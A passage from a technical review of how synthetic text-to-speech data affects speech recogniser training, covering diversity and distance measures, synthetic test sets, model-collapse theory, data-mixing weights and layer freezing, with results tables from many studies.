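| 50% | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 138 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 106 |

When one synthetic voice makes up 90% of the examples, the collection still includes all 100 people, but it is only about as varied as one split equally between two voices. The score weights each voice by its share of the examples, as the mixed loss does.

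Real voices are partly alike, so actual scores would be lower. They would also depend on the similarity function. For example, 100 monotone voices would score as highly varied if similarity were based on speaker embeddings. Random noise could also score well, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using a measure of quality alongside the score.

Other diversity measures can give a different answer for the same data. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on whether they respond to the number of categories, how evenly the items divide among them, and how different the categories are. The most common measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Part of the problem is that the average levels off as categories are added. If all voices are equally common and completely unlike one another, it is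 0.90 for 10 voices and 0.99 for 100. Graph entropy did best overall, but the tests used simulated points and text, so it may not be the best choice for speech.

### Combining several distances

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, combine distances for four aspects of speech: speaker, prosody, intelligibility and a general factor. For each feature, they compare the synthetic speech with real speech and with several kinds of noise, then compute

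score = 100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

The score compares the synthetic speech's distance from real speech with its distance from the nearest kind of noise. Synthetic speech that is nine times as far from that noise as from real speech scores 90. The overall score is the average of four aspect scores, each of which is itself an average.

To test TTSDS2, Minixhofer and colleagues collected more than 11,000 listener ratings of 20 voice-cloning systems on clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's speech. Its rank correlation with the ratings averaged 0.67 and was never below 0.50. None of the other measures they tested was as consistent. A Fréchet distance based on a general audio network had correlations from −0.22 to 0.45, which again shows how much the results depend on the embeddings.

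TTSDS2 needs only 50 to 100 clips, but a high score doesn't guarantee good training data. It was validated against listeners' ratings, which are a poor guide to variety. It also omits an earlier version's factor for noise and recording artefacts, although recording conditions have mattered a great deal in training experiments. MaskGCT scored 91.8 and F5-TTS 91.2, close to the 93.2 of real speech. Yet Yang and colleagues found that MaskGCT varied its prosody far more than F5-TTS when repeating a sentence in the same voice. The TTSDS2 evaluation didn't test for this, because each system read each sentence only once.

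### Close to real speech or different from it

A synthetic set that exactly copied the real training recordings would have a distance of zero on every measure but add nothing new. So when the training data also includes real speech, a closer synthetic set isn't necessarily more useful. In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both closeness and added variety for stuttered Mandarin speech.

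One study adapted two text-to-speech systems to imitate a collection of real stuttered speech. CosyVoice 2 generated whole sentences, while MaskGCT regenerated only the stuttered part of a recording and left most of the original in place. The study fine-tuned ten recognisers on each synthetic set, with and without the real recordings, and measured character error rates on real speech.

| Measure | CosyVoice 2 | MaskGCT |
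|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance from real speech | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| MMD² from real speech | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Rise in Vendi score when added to real speech | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Recognisers with the lower error rate, synthetic only | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Recognisers with the lower error rate, real and synthetic | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

MaskGCT's speech was closer to the real recordings and usually worked better as the only training data, but CosyVoice 2's speech, which added more variety, usually worked better when combined with the real recordings. For a small version of Whisper, adding CosyVoice 2's speech to the real recordings cut the error rate from 8.75% to 7.76%, while adding MaskGCT's cut it to 8.34%. In a separate run, using the real recordings twice gave an error rate of 8.84%, so the benefit didn't come from having more examples.

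This fits the theory that real speech anchors the solution while synthetic speech supplies variation that the real recordings lack. But the two sets differ in many ways besides closeness and variety, and several of the differences in error rate are under 0.1 points. Lu and colleagues report the trade-off without claiming to have shown its cause. The trade-off does suggest that a developer who plans to mix in real speech shouldn't choose a TTS system solely by how close its output is to real speech.

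### Training on synthetic speech and testing on real speech

The WER ratio doesn't require choosing an embedding because it measures errors on real speech, which are what the developer cares about. Alharthi and colleagues argue that it is also a better way to judge a TTS system than the common reverse test, in which a recogniser trained on real speech transcribes synthetic speech.

The reverse test is misleading because synthetic speech can be easy to recognise without resembling real speech. In the earlier example, where two sounds average 0 and 4 on an acoustic measurement, a recogniser trained on real speech puts the boundary at about 2. It makes no errors on synthetic examples that cluster tightly around 0 and 4. It also makes none on examples that cluster around −3 and 7, although hardly any real speech has those values. Training on the synthetic examples instead can expose the mismatch,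 because the resulting boundary may misclassify real speech.

Alharthi and colleagues tried both tests on three TTS systems. For each system, they fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 10 hours of its speech.

| Speech | Reverse test: WER on this speech | WER on real speech after training on it | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.57% | 3.1% | 3.69 |
| StyleTTS | 18.7% | 3.3% | 3.68 |
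| MQTTS | 29.35% | 3.9% | 3.66 |
| YourTTS | 22.1% | 4.5% | 3.59 |

In the reverse test, StyleTTS did better than real speech. The test that trains on synthetic speech ranked real speech first and put the three systems in the same order as the listeners did. This is weak evidence that the training test predicts listeners' ratings, and the argument for the test supports it better. A random ordering of three systems would match the listeners' order one time in six, and the listeners' ratings were very close.

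*Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* shows how a developer could choose the wrong recogniser by testing on synthetic speech.

| Whisper fine-tuned on | WER, synthetic children's speech | WER, real children's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Synthetic speech | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Real speech | 4.4% | 8.8% |

According to the Fraunhofer researchers, the synthetic test shows only how large the mismatch between synthetic and real speech is. Fine-tuning on synthetic speech removed 73% of the errors on that test, but 17% on real children's speech. The recogniser trained on synthetic speech also did better on the synthetic test than the one trained on real speech, but made about twice as many errors on real children's speech.

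In the emotion experiment by Ge and colleagues, the classifier trained on human speech did much worse on synthetic recordings, so synthetic tests aren't always too easy. A poor result on this kind of test can reveal a mismatch between synthetic and real speech, but a good result doesn't rule one out.

The WER ratio depends on the recogniser as well as the speech, as Hilmes and colleagues showed by comparing three types of recogniser. Earlier training on real speech also hides much of the gap. The ratio for StyleTTS was only about 1.06, but Whisper had learned from a huge amount of real speech before it was trained on the 10 hours of synthetic speech. Ratios from different studies are therefore hard to compare. A ratio for purely synthetic training also doesn't show how well the synthetic speech will work when mixed with real speech.

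### What a synthetic test set is worth

Even when synthetic speech is a poor guide to which training data works best, it may still help estimate how well a finished recogniser works. *Synthetic Twins* expresses the quality of such an estimate as a number of real recordings. Let *W* be a recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, *W*(S) its WER on the synthetic set and *Ŵ*(*n*) its WER on *n* real recordings chosen at random. The worth of the synthetic set is the *n* for which

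E|*Ŵ*(*n*) − *W*| = |*W*(S) − *W*|

where both sides are averages over several recognisers. A set worth 50 therefore estimates the real WER about as accurately as 50 random recordings would. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the synthetic set's error roughly quadruples its worth.

Researchers at Ata Technology Platforms in Istanbul made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice. They started with a TTS system's built-in voices, then cloned the original speakers and imitated each recording's channel by matching its frequency balance, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression. They tested six recognisers on each version. In the table, sentence agreement is the rank correlation between errors on the real sentences and errors on their copies.

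| Copies | Average WER gap | Sentence agreement | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, built-in voices | 5.8 points | 0.38 | 9 |
| XTTS, built-in voices, real channel | 1.9 points | 0.35 | 45 |
| XTTS, cloned speakers | 3.6 points | 0.44 | 32 |
| XTTS, cloned speakers, real channel | 5.2 points | 0.44 | 19 |
| Chatterbox, built-in voices | 2.7 points | 0.41 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, cloned speakers | 3.4 points | 0.55 | 21 |
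| Chatterbox, cloned speakers, real channel | 1.4 points | 0.50 | 122 |
| The real recordings themselves | 0 points | 1.00 | 251 |

The real recordings are worth fewer than 507 because the researchers chose ones that had a match by the same speaker, not a random sample. With all 19 recognisers, the best Chatterbox copies were worth only 70. The 95% interval for 122 runs from 49 to 239, and 122 comes from the best of many versions, so a developer would probably get less from a new set.

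More realistic copies weren't always worth more. XTTS's built-in voices were too easy to recognise, so adding the real channel helped. Its clones were already about as hard to recognise as real speech, and adding the channel made them too hard. A third system, VoxCPM2, produced the closest clones and the best sentence agreement, at 0.62, but its clones were so easy to recognise that they were worth only three recordings. Worth is based on the average error rate, which a set can match even when the errors fall on different sentences than they do in real speech.

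The researchers therefore recommend checking sentence agreement separately and using a small set of real recordings to choose the TTS system and decide whether to imitate the channel. They also point out that a synthetic set worth ten real recordings can't justify reporting word error rate (WER) to one decimal place. In a second Turkish collection, voice cloning raised the synthetic set's worth from 8 real recordings to 52.

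### Where a recogniser separates the two kinds of speech

Before adapting their recogniser to banking calls, Labrak and colleagues ran real and synthetic calls through it and compared the outputs at each of the 28 layers of its language model. For one measure, they reduced the outputs to two dimensions, estimated the density of each kind of speech across the plane, and added up the smaller of the two densities at every point. The result is 0 if the two densities never overlap and 1 if they are identical.

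| Change to the synthetic speech | Overlap, layer 3 | Overlap, layer 14 | Overlap, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Added noise | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Higher pitch | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Faster speech | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Real and synthetic speech differed most clearly in the first half of the recogniser's layers. By the last layer, which produces the text, most of the difference had gone. This makes sense, since the correct transcript doesn't depend on whether the voice is real.

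Making synthetic speech harder to separate from real speech didn't reliably make it better training material. Removing low frequencies barely changed the overlap, yet combining that with a higher pitch gave the lowest WER (8.58%) of the filtered versions with echo. Speeding up the speech was among the changes that most reduced separation in the early layers, by another measure, but without echo it slightly raised WER. A recogniser may separate recordings by features that don't affect its transcripts, and removing those differences wouldn't make the transcripts more accurate.

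The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Judging by Labrak and colleagues' repeated conditions, the differences in WER are within normal variation. Adding noise increased the overlap most, but they didn't report WER for noisy speech. The two measures also give different results for faster speech, where the overlap in the table hardly changed. For now, developers can use layer-by-layer measurements to decide where to look for a problem, but they still have to train and test a recogniser to find out whether a change helps.

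### A diagnostic procedure

A developer who suspects that synthetic speech is harming a recogniser can check with a fairly small set of experiments:

1. **Hold out real speakers.** Set aside recordings of people whose voices appear in neither the recogniser's training data nor the TTS system's, and who didn't provide voices for cloning. Use some of them to choose checkpoints and the rest for the final test. Their microphones, rooms and speaking styles should match the intended use.

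2. **Train a baseline on real speech alone.** Repeat it with several random seeds, because the spread between runs shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything. Train another version with the real recordings repeated until the set is as large as the planned mix. If that version improves just as much as the mix, the benefit came from longer training.

3. **Vary the synthetic share.** Keep the same real recordings and train at shares such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, counting repeats. Record how often each run uses each real recording, since this can change along with the share. Report results for individual speakers too, because an average can hide a large loss for people who speak unusually fast or have a different accent.

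4. **Compare one voice with many.** At the share where errors start to rise, synthesise the same sentences in many voices with the same TTS system and the same audio processing. Repeat the single-voice run with several different voices. If only the single-voice runs do worse than the baseline, the lack of speakers is the likely cause. If the many-voice runs do equally badly, the developer should look for a problem they share, such as clean sound, uniform timing or wrong transcripts, and can use the distances for single properties to decide which to test next.

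## Synthetic training data and distribution shift outside speech

Developers of image, text and music models also supplement scarce human data with generated examples. Some of their experiments separate causes that the speech studies do not, and their theories help explain why synthetic data can help in one study and hurt in another.

### The best weight for biased data

In the earlier averaging example, 90 biased synthetic measurements did harm when pooled with ten real ones but helped at a combined weight of 37%. That weight follows from an expression for the error by Jain and colleagues. If *n* real and *m* synthetic measurements each have a variance of 1, and the synthetic average is wrong by *b*, the error is lowest when the synthetic weight is

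*s* = (1/*n*) / (*b*² + 1/*m* + 1/*n*)

The error is then (1 − *s*)/*n*, compared with 1/*n* for real data alone, so the best weight is also the proportion by which synthetic data reduce the error. With *b* = 0.4 and *m* = 90, the reduction is 37% for 10 real measurements, 5.5% for 100 and 0.6% for 1,000.

Even badly biased data help slightly. If the synthetic average is wrong by 4 instead of 0.4, the best weight to give it alongside ten real measurements is 0.6%, and the error falls from 0.1000 to 0.0994. A small weight *s* adds a squared bias of only *b*²*s*² but lowers the variance from the real measurements by about 2*s*/*n*, and when *s* is tiny, *s*² is negligible next to *s*. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, the classical statistical result that pulling several estimates towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount makes them more accurate overall.

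They also propose a scaling law for more realistic models. Let *R* be the error on real test data after training on the real data alone, *S* the error after training on the synthetic data alone, and *S*∞ the error that would remain with unlimited synthetic data. All three count only the error above the lowest achievable level. The predicted error of a mix is

*s*² *S*∞ + [*s*² (*S* − *S*∞)^(1/β) + (1 − *s*)² *R*^(1/β)]^β

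where β describes how quickly the error falls as real data grow. Suppose that *R* is 4, *S* is 10, *S*∞ is 9 and β is 0.5.

| Synthetic weight | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 |
| 22% | 3.56 |
| 50% | 4.31 |
| 90% | 8.27 |
| 100% | 10.00 |

The synthetic data are much worse than the real data here, but giving them a weight of 22% still lowers the error by 11%. A developer can estimate all the inputs by training on each source separately at a few sizes, then predict the best mix without trying every mix.

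Jain and colleagues tested the law on film reviews supplemented with reviews from another site, on two photograph collections with no categories in common, and on survival records of women with cancer supplemented with men's records. The law's predictions were generally close to the average of ten runs. But the added data in these tests were also real, and presumably vary much more than one synthetic voice does.

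### Recent mixing experiments with scans and text

Shidani and colleagues tested their prediction that loss follows a U-shaped curve as the share of synthetic data grows. They trained a model to outline multiple sclerosis damage in brain scans, using 100 real scans and between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. The loss on other real scans was lowest with about twice as much synthetic data as real, or 67% of the total. When they made the synthetic scans less realistic by leaving some noise in them, the curve became sharper.

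Their theory predicted a best ratio of 1.96, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the prediction depends on the scale of the pixel values and drops to 0.12 when they are normalised. The generator had also trained on many other scans from the same organisation, so its output contained information that the 100 real scans lacked. A TTS system trained on thousands of speakers can help a recogniser in the same way. It would add much less information if it were trained only on the developer's few recordings.

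In another test, the real training scans came from one organisation and the test scans from another. Good synthetic scans in the second organisation's style helped considerably, but noisy ones were less useful than extra real scans from the first organisation. This suggests that a developer who needs to transcribe telephone calls could find well-made synthetic calls more useful than real audiobooks, but poorly made ones less useful.

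Results for text again depend on the kind of synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that language models did best when about 30% of their training text was high-quality rephrased text and the rest came from the web. With another kind of synthetic text, the best share was often below 5% for smaller models and datasets. The 30% figure is approximate because the search behind it tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Its match with the 30% found for banking calls and air traffic control is probably a coincidence.

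Developers may not have to repeat such searches with full-size models. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes how a few training runs with models of under a billion parameters can predict the best mixture for an eight-billion-parameter model. This shortcut may be unreliable for speech, because the same synthetic speech helped Hu and colleagues' small recogniser and harmed their large one.

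### Model collapse

A generative model learns from a finite sample, which may miss rare cases. If one person in 1,000 speaks a certain dialect, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no speakers. A model that perfectly reproduces a sample without any speakers will never generate the dialect, and neither will a later model trained only on its output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the decline that results when models learn from earlier models' output. Rare cases disappear early on, and after many rounds of training the output may have little variety and barely resemble the original data.

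Besides sampling, distribution shift can come from a model that is too simple to represent the data or a training objective that distorts them. More data won't fix either problem. Some TTS systems, for instance, sound flat because their training objective favors averaged speech.

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models predicted real text less well. When they put a random 10% of the original articles back into each round, the decline was minor. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random, so it probably discarded rare wording from the start.

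Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that if developers keep all the earlier data and add each new synthetic set to it, the error in a simple linear model stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value. The synthetic set from round *k* makes up 1/*k* of the data, so its noise adds only 1/*k*² as much squared error as the noise in the first round.

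| Round | Error if new data replace old | Error if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 1.63 |

Experiments with small language models and a model that generates molecular shapes showed the same contrast. With images of faces, however, the error rose slowly even when all the data was kept, and the model seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

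*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies how much weight to give real data when developers add fresh real data in each round of training. For a common form of regression, it proves under several sets of assumptions that there is a single best weight.

### Why a small synthetic share can set a floor

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training in which the dataset grows but the synthetic share stays fixed. They assumed that the synthetic data give systematically different answers for the same inputs. For a linear model with *d* parameters, *N* examples in total and a noise variance of 1, the error on real data is approximately

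*d*/*N* + *s*²*c*²

where *c*² measures how much the real and synthetic answers disagree. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

The paper is best known for claiming that a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse, although the literature survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1%. Neither number is a threshold. If *c*² is 1, a 10% share sets an error floor of 0.01, which matches the error from real data alone at 100 examples per parameter. A 1% share sets a floor of 0.0001, which only starts to matter at around 10,000 examples per parameter.

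Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with the weighting method of Jain and colleagues, although they present it as a limit on that method. In the averaging example, the best weight for the synthetic data fell from 37% to 0.6% as the real data grew from 10 measurements to 1,000. Synthetic data can therefore help with a real dataset of any size, as long as its weight keeps shrinking as the real dataset grows.

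The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more, until they have more parameters than training examples. Hu and colleagues' two recognisers fit the first part of this prediction. Dohmatob and colleagues trained language models of three sizes on synthetic stories alone. The larger ones did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens (word fragments) and worse with more than 30 billion. When they mixed real and synthetic stories, the synthetic ones slowed the models' improvement. They expect the improvement would eventually stop, but they didn't train for long enough to see this.

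### How the assumptions differ

These papers seem to contradict one another mainly because they make different assumptions.

| Work | Rounds | Real data | What is wrong with the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Many | None or 10% kept | They lose rare cases, and errors build up |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Many | All kept | Each round adds new random noise |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One | A fixed share of a growing dataset | The answers are consistently wrong |
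| Typical training on TTS speech | One | Usually all kept | The transcripts are right, but the sound lacks variety |

None of the three matches the speech problem. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues reuses the same inputs in every round and regenerates only the answers, so the inputs can't lose variety. Dohmatob and colleagues also give real and synthetic inputs the same distribution in their main results. TTS speech has the opposite fault, with mostly correct transcripts but inputs that cover too little. The error floor from Dohmatob and colleagues therefore doesn't apply directly to speech. A similar floor could still appear if a recogniser can't represent one solution that suits both real and synthetic speech, or if training stops before finding it.

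Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

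Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers discarding their real data. They take the loss of rare cases more seriously. That definition is the most relevant to speech, because an average error rate can hide harm to people with uncommon accents.

### One round of training on synthetic speech

Training a recogniser on TTS speech resembles the first round of model collapse. The TTS system learns from a limited set of recordings, loses some of their variety, and then produces the speech the recogniser learns from.

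Most of the decline in a model's performance can happen in the first round of training on generated data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained their molecule model only on generated data, it got much worse in the first round and only slightly worse after that. Averages can also shift in one round. Nishi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on routes through a maze, and it learned to solve the maze but took longer routes than the ones in its training data.

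The main difference is that errors don't normally build up, because the recogniser produces text and the TTS system doesn't learn from that text. A feedback loop could form if developers trained new TTS systems on web audio that contained a lot of synthetic speech.

Model collapse gradually destroys a model's ability to produce rare cases, whereas using one speaker embedding removes all the variety between speakers from the collection at once. The TTS system may still be able to produce other voices, and the words can still be as varied as the input text.

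Keeping the real recordings stops errors from growing over many rounds, but a single round can still do harm, as Rosenberg and colleagues' single-voice result shows.

### Making the simulation wider than reality

Researchers who train robots and vision systems in simulation often use domain randomisation. They vary the lighting, textures, camera positions and so on over a wide range, so that the real world falls inside it. Many of the resulting scenes look unrealistic. Zehren, Alunno and Bientinesi (2024), in *Analyzing and reducing the synthetic-to-real transfer gap in Music Information Retrieval*, note that it isn't known how much realism is necessary if the data are diverse enough.

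The theory of Odunlami and colleagues helps explain why a wide range can work. Suppose that no kind of real example is more than *M* times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Any set of mistakes is then at most *M* times as common on real data, so

real error ≤ *M* × synthetic error

If an accent makes up 5% of real speech and 0.5% of the synthetic speech, *M* is at least 10. If the synthetic speech leaves the accent out entirely, no finite *M* exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of synthetic speech in a single voice, because it leaves out almost all speakers.

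Odunlami and colleagues tested the favourable case with simulated points, where the real points lay in a ring and the synthetic ones filled a disc that covered it. Over 100 runs, networks trained on the synthetic points improved about as fast as those trained on real ones, but their results varied much more when there were few examples. They recommend generating far more synthetic examples than the number of real ones needed, because many will land where no real data exist. This advice assumes that the synthetic range covers the real one, so it doesn't support generating more speech in one voice.

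When synthetic data doesn't cover the full range of real data, the harm depends on what is missing. When Odunlami and colleagues moved the synthetic points across the line separating two classes, one class vanished from the training data and accuracy fell to chance. Moving the points along that line usually did much less harm. By analogy, a missing kind of voice should matter most when it changes the cues that distinguish speech sounds.

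Generated images are probably in this uncovered situation. Odunlami and colleagues made animal pictures with four current generators, and a neural network could tell them from the original photographs almost perfectly. Yet across network designs, error on the synthetic images accounted for up to 92% of the variance in error on real ones. This is a good reason not to treat a detectable difference between real and synthetic speech as proof of harm.

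Other theory seems to favour realism over variety. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives an upper limit on error on real data, and this limit rises when synthetic examples lie far from real ones, as many do in domain randomisation. But the limit can rise without the error itself rising, and in speech, the room echo that Labrak and colleagues added helped even though it made the calls sound less natural.

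### Synthetic drum kits

Drum transcription is the closest parallel to the problem of a single synthetic voice. The task is to identify which drum was struck and when in a music recording. Labelled recordings are scarce, so researchers generate them by playing digital scores through software instruments. Each instrument setting, or preset, has its own sound, much as each synthetic speaker has its own voice.

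Three earlier synthetic collections used 8, 43 and 57 drum presets. Zehren and colleagues built one with 512, using drum patterns that professional musicians had played on electronic instruments. They trained models on between 1 and 8,192 tracks, tested them on real music and fitted the curve

loss ≈ *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + γ

where *n* is the number of tracks and γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The real test recordings were the same each time, so differences in γ mainly reflect how well the training data matched them. Real training music gave the lowest γ, the new collection came next, and the collection with eight presets had the highest.

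The loss on real music levelled off for every collection, but with the new synthetic collection, the loss on other synthetic tracks was still falling. A developer who tested only on synthetic tracks would have concluded that more of the same data would help.

Zehren and colleagues then varied the number of presets. Using each preset for more than two to four tracks brought little further benefit, while using more presets for the same number of tracks lowered the loss on real music. The tracks average about three minutes, so most of a preset's benefit came from its first 6 to 12 minutes of music, roughly. This result suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should add voices before adding hours to each one, though the figure in minutes won't carry over directly to speech.

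They also removed the musicians' natural variation by moving every note to the nearest sixteenth and reducing loudness to two levels, while keeping the same notes and presets. This lowered the loss on synthetic tracks and raised it on real music, as one would expect if flat prosody makes synthetic speech easy to learn from but a poor preparation for real speech. The parallel isn't exact, because a drum transcriber has to output the timing of the notes, whereas a speech transcript doesn't include timing.

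Adding a piano behind the drums lowered the loss on real music considerably. Adding a bass guitar lowered it slightly further, but a fourth instrument made no difference. Zehren and colleagues tested each of these changes separately and never combined few presets with mechanical timing, so their results don't show whether the two kinds of uniformity make each other worse.

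## Ways to train on synthetic speech without losing accuracy on real speech

A developer with only one synthetic voice can look for more voices. They can also change how much weight the synthetic speech gets in training and choose which parts of the recogniser to train on it.

### Choosing and filtering the speech

Voice cloning is the most direct way to add speakers, but it doesn't always help when real recordings are available. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, fine-tuning Whisper on cloned voices and real storytelling recordings gave a word error rate of 9.2%, no better than the 8.8% from real speech alone. A developer who has recordings of only one person can also convert them into other voices, as Casanova and colleagues did.

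Cloned speech needs to be checked for faulty clips before it is used for training. *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024) cloned a collection of one-word commands and trained small classifiers on the copies. These classifiers got 89–90% of real commands right, compared with over 98% after training on the real collection. Using a recogniser to filter out faulty clips raised accuracy by more than two percentage points.

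Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate filter called rejection sampling. They trained a small network to estimate the probability *D* that a recording is real, then kept each synthetic recording with probability

*D* / (*M*(1 − *D*))

where *M* is the largest value of *D*/(1 − *D*) found so far. If *M* is 4, the filter keeps every recording with a *D* of 0.8 and a quarter of those with a *D* of 0.5. This thins out the kinds of speech that the TTS system produces too often. For their large recogniser, it lowered WER on harder speech from 7.4% to 7.0%, close to the 6.9% from real speech alone.

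The filter would help little with synthetic speech from a single flat voice. Its network scores each recording using five numbers, such as an existing recogniser's loss and WER, and none of them directly measures voice or intonation. Hu and colleagues also point out that rejecting recordings can't add speech that the TTS system never generates.

Developers can choose the sentences as well as the recordings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Phoneme-Guided TTS Augmentation for ASR*, ranked candidate sentences by their phonemes, or speech sounds. A sentence *t* with *n* phonemes gets the score

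score(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ π(*p*ᵢ)

where π(*p*) is the share of phoneme *p* in the real training transcripts. The researchers synthesised the sentences with the highest scores, which are full of common sounds. It might seem better to favour rare sounds, since the real speech already covers the common ones, but that did worse in eight of ten comparisons.

Guided selection beat random selection on nine of 13 test sets in four languages. The largest improvement was on Portuguese audiobooks, where the word error rate fell from 74.56% to 60.15%, a relative reduction of 19.3%. Guided selection did worse than random selection on two Arabic test sets and on the Italian and Portuguese parts of Common Voice.

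Sentence length may explain some of this. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the guided sentences were longer than the random ones and produced 21–35% more audio. The extra audio can't explain the whole improvement on Portuguese audiobooks, because training on a larger random set, which probably contained more audio, still gave a WER of 69.12%. But long sentences may have suited the audiobooks, since guided selection made little difference in these languages on Common Voice, whose recordings are short.

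Wang and colleagues also tested filtering the recordings they cloned, dropping those that were unusually short, long, fast or slow, or that didn't match their transcripts. With the same sentences and the same number of synthetic recordings, filtering lowered WER on Common Voice from 11.70% to 11.11% in French and from 11.45% to 11.16% in Italian.

Selecting for variety can reduce accuracy when the synthetic set is small. Kumar and colleagues compared several ways to choose an hour of synthetic banking calls. Random choice gave a word error rate of 40.21%, while choosing the most acoustically varied recordings gave 59.67%, apparently because that method picked the strangest ones. At 25 hours, none of their five selection methods beat random choice.

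### Giving real speech more weight

Less varied synthetic speech should stop helping at a smaller weight in the training loss. An Amazon test with eight voices comes close to showing this. In *Exploring the application of synthetic audio in training keyword spotters*, Werchniak, Barra Chicote and colleagues trained small models to detect the word "Alexa". They combined real recordings with synthetic speech in either the eight American voices of Amazon's TTS service or 90,000 artificial voices from an experimental system. They added noise and echo to both, and varied the weight of the synthetic speech.

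The table shows the change in an overall measure of missed and false detections, compared with training on real speech alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Weight of synthetic speech | Eight voices | 90,000 voices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.6% | −5.8% |
| 50% | +10.3% | −3.1% |
| 75% | +11.9% | −11.3% |
| 100% | +75.6% | +28.9% |

The eight voices helped only at a weight of 25%, while the 90,000 voices helped at every weight below 100%. The eight voices sounded more human, so sound quality can't explain the difference. But the two TTS systems also differed in other ways, and the uneven results for the 90,000 voices suggest that chance had some effect.

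Developers can also change the weight during training. For *SynthASR* (2021), another Amazon team took a recogniser trained on 50,000 hours of real speech and taught it the names of medicines without real recordings of them. The team made 5,000 hours of synthetic speech by putting 600 medicine names into 150 sentence templates and using 500 voices. They then trained the recogniser in four stages. In some stages, they froze the encoder (the layers that process the sound) or penalised changes to the recogniser's parameters. Errors in the table are relative to a starting value of 100.

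| Stage | Synthetic share | Restriction | Errors, general speech | Errors, medicine names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | Encoder frozen | 101.32 | 21.06 |
| 2 | 2% | None | 100.98 | 13.70 |
| 3 | 0% | Penalty on changes | 100.89 | 21.47 |
| 4 | 0% | None | 99.72 | 34.56 |

The final recogniser made 65% fewer errors on medicine names without getting worse at general speech. But the last two stages lowered general errors by only about 1% and made errors on medicine names two and a half times as common. A developer who can accept a 1% rise in general errors would do better to stop after the second stage.

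Replay, a simpler method, keeps some of the original training speech in every batch. In *Can Unpaired Textual Data Replace Synthetic Speech in ASR Model Adaptation?*, D'Alterio, Hensel and Awwad Shiekh Hasan (2023) taught a German recogniser the commands for a new voice-assistant skill using batches of 90% original and 10% synthetic speech. Errors on real recordings of the commands fell by about 90%, and errors on general speech barely changed. An older TTS system that joins recorded fragments worked almost as well as a modern one, so how natural the synthetic speech sounds may matter little when the aim is to teach new words and real speech fills most of each batch.

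### Freezing the layers that process sound

With the encoder frozen, even a single voice can be useful. Let *a* stand for the encoder's parameters and *b* for the rest. In the earlier formula for the displacement, synthetic speech moves both. If the developer freezes *a*, only *b* can move:

displacement of *b* ≈ −*s* H_b⁻¹ ∇_b L_syn(θ_r)

Here H_b and ∇_b are the parts of the curvature and gradient that correspond to *b*. Training can no longer tune the encoder to one person's vocal tract or to a silent room. If the encoder has already learned from many people, it should produce similar output for "nine" in any voice. The remaining layers then mostly learn which words are likely and how to spell them, and speech from one voice works about as well for this as speech from many.

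Joshi and Singh (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Domain Adaptation in End to End ASR Systems*, fine-tuned speech recognisers at Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The recognisers had already been trained on 6,500 hours of real speech, and the fine-tuning added either 4,000 hours of synthetic product searches or 5,000 hours of synthetic addresses. All the synthetic speech had the same studio voice, with no added noise. The test recordings came from many real customers in noisy places.

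One recogniser was an encoder–decoder. The other used CTC, a design with a single stack of layers and no separate decoder.

| Recogniser | Layers fine-tuned | WER, searches | WER, addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | None | 25.31% | 39.42% |
| Encoder–decoder | Final layer | 16.25% | 22.57% |
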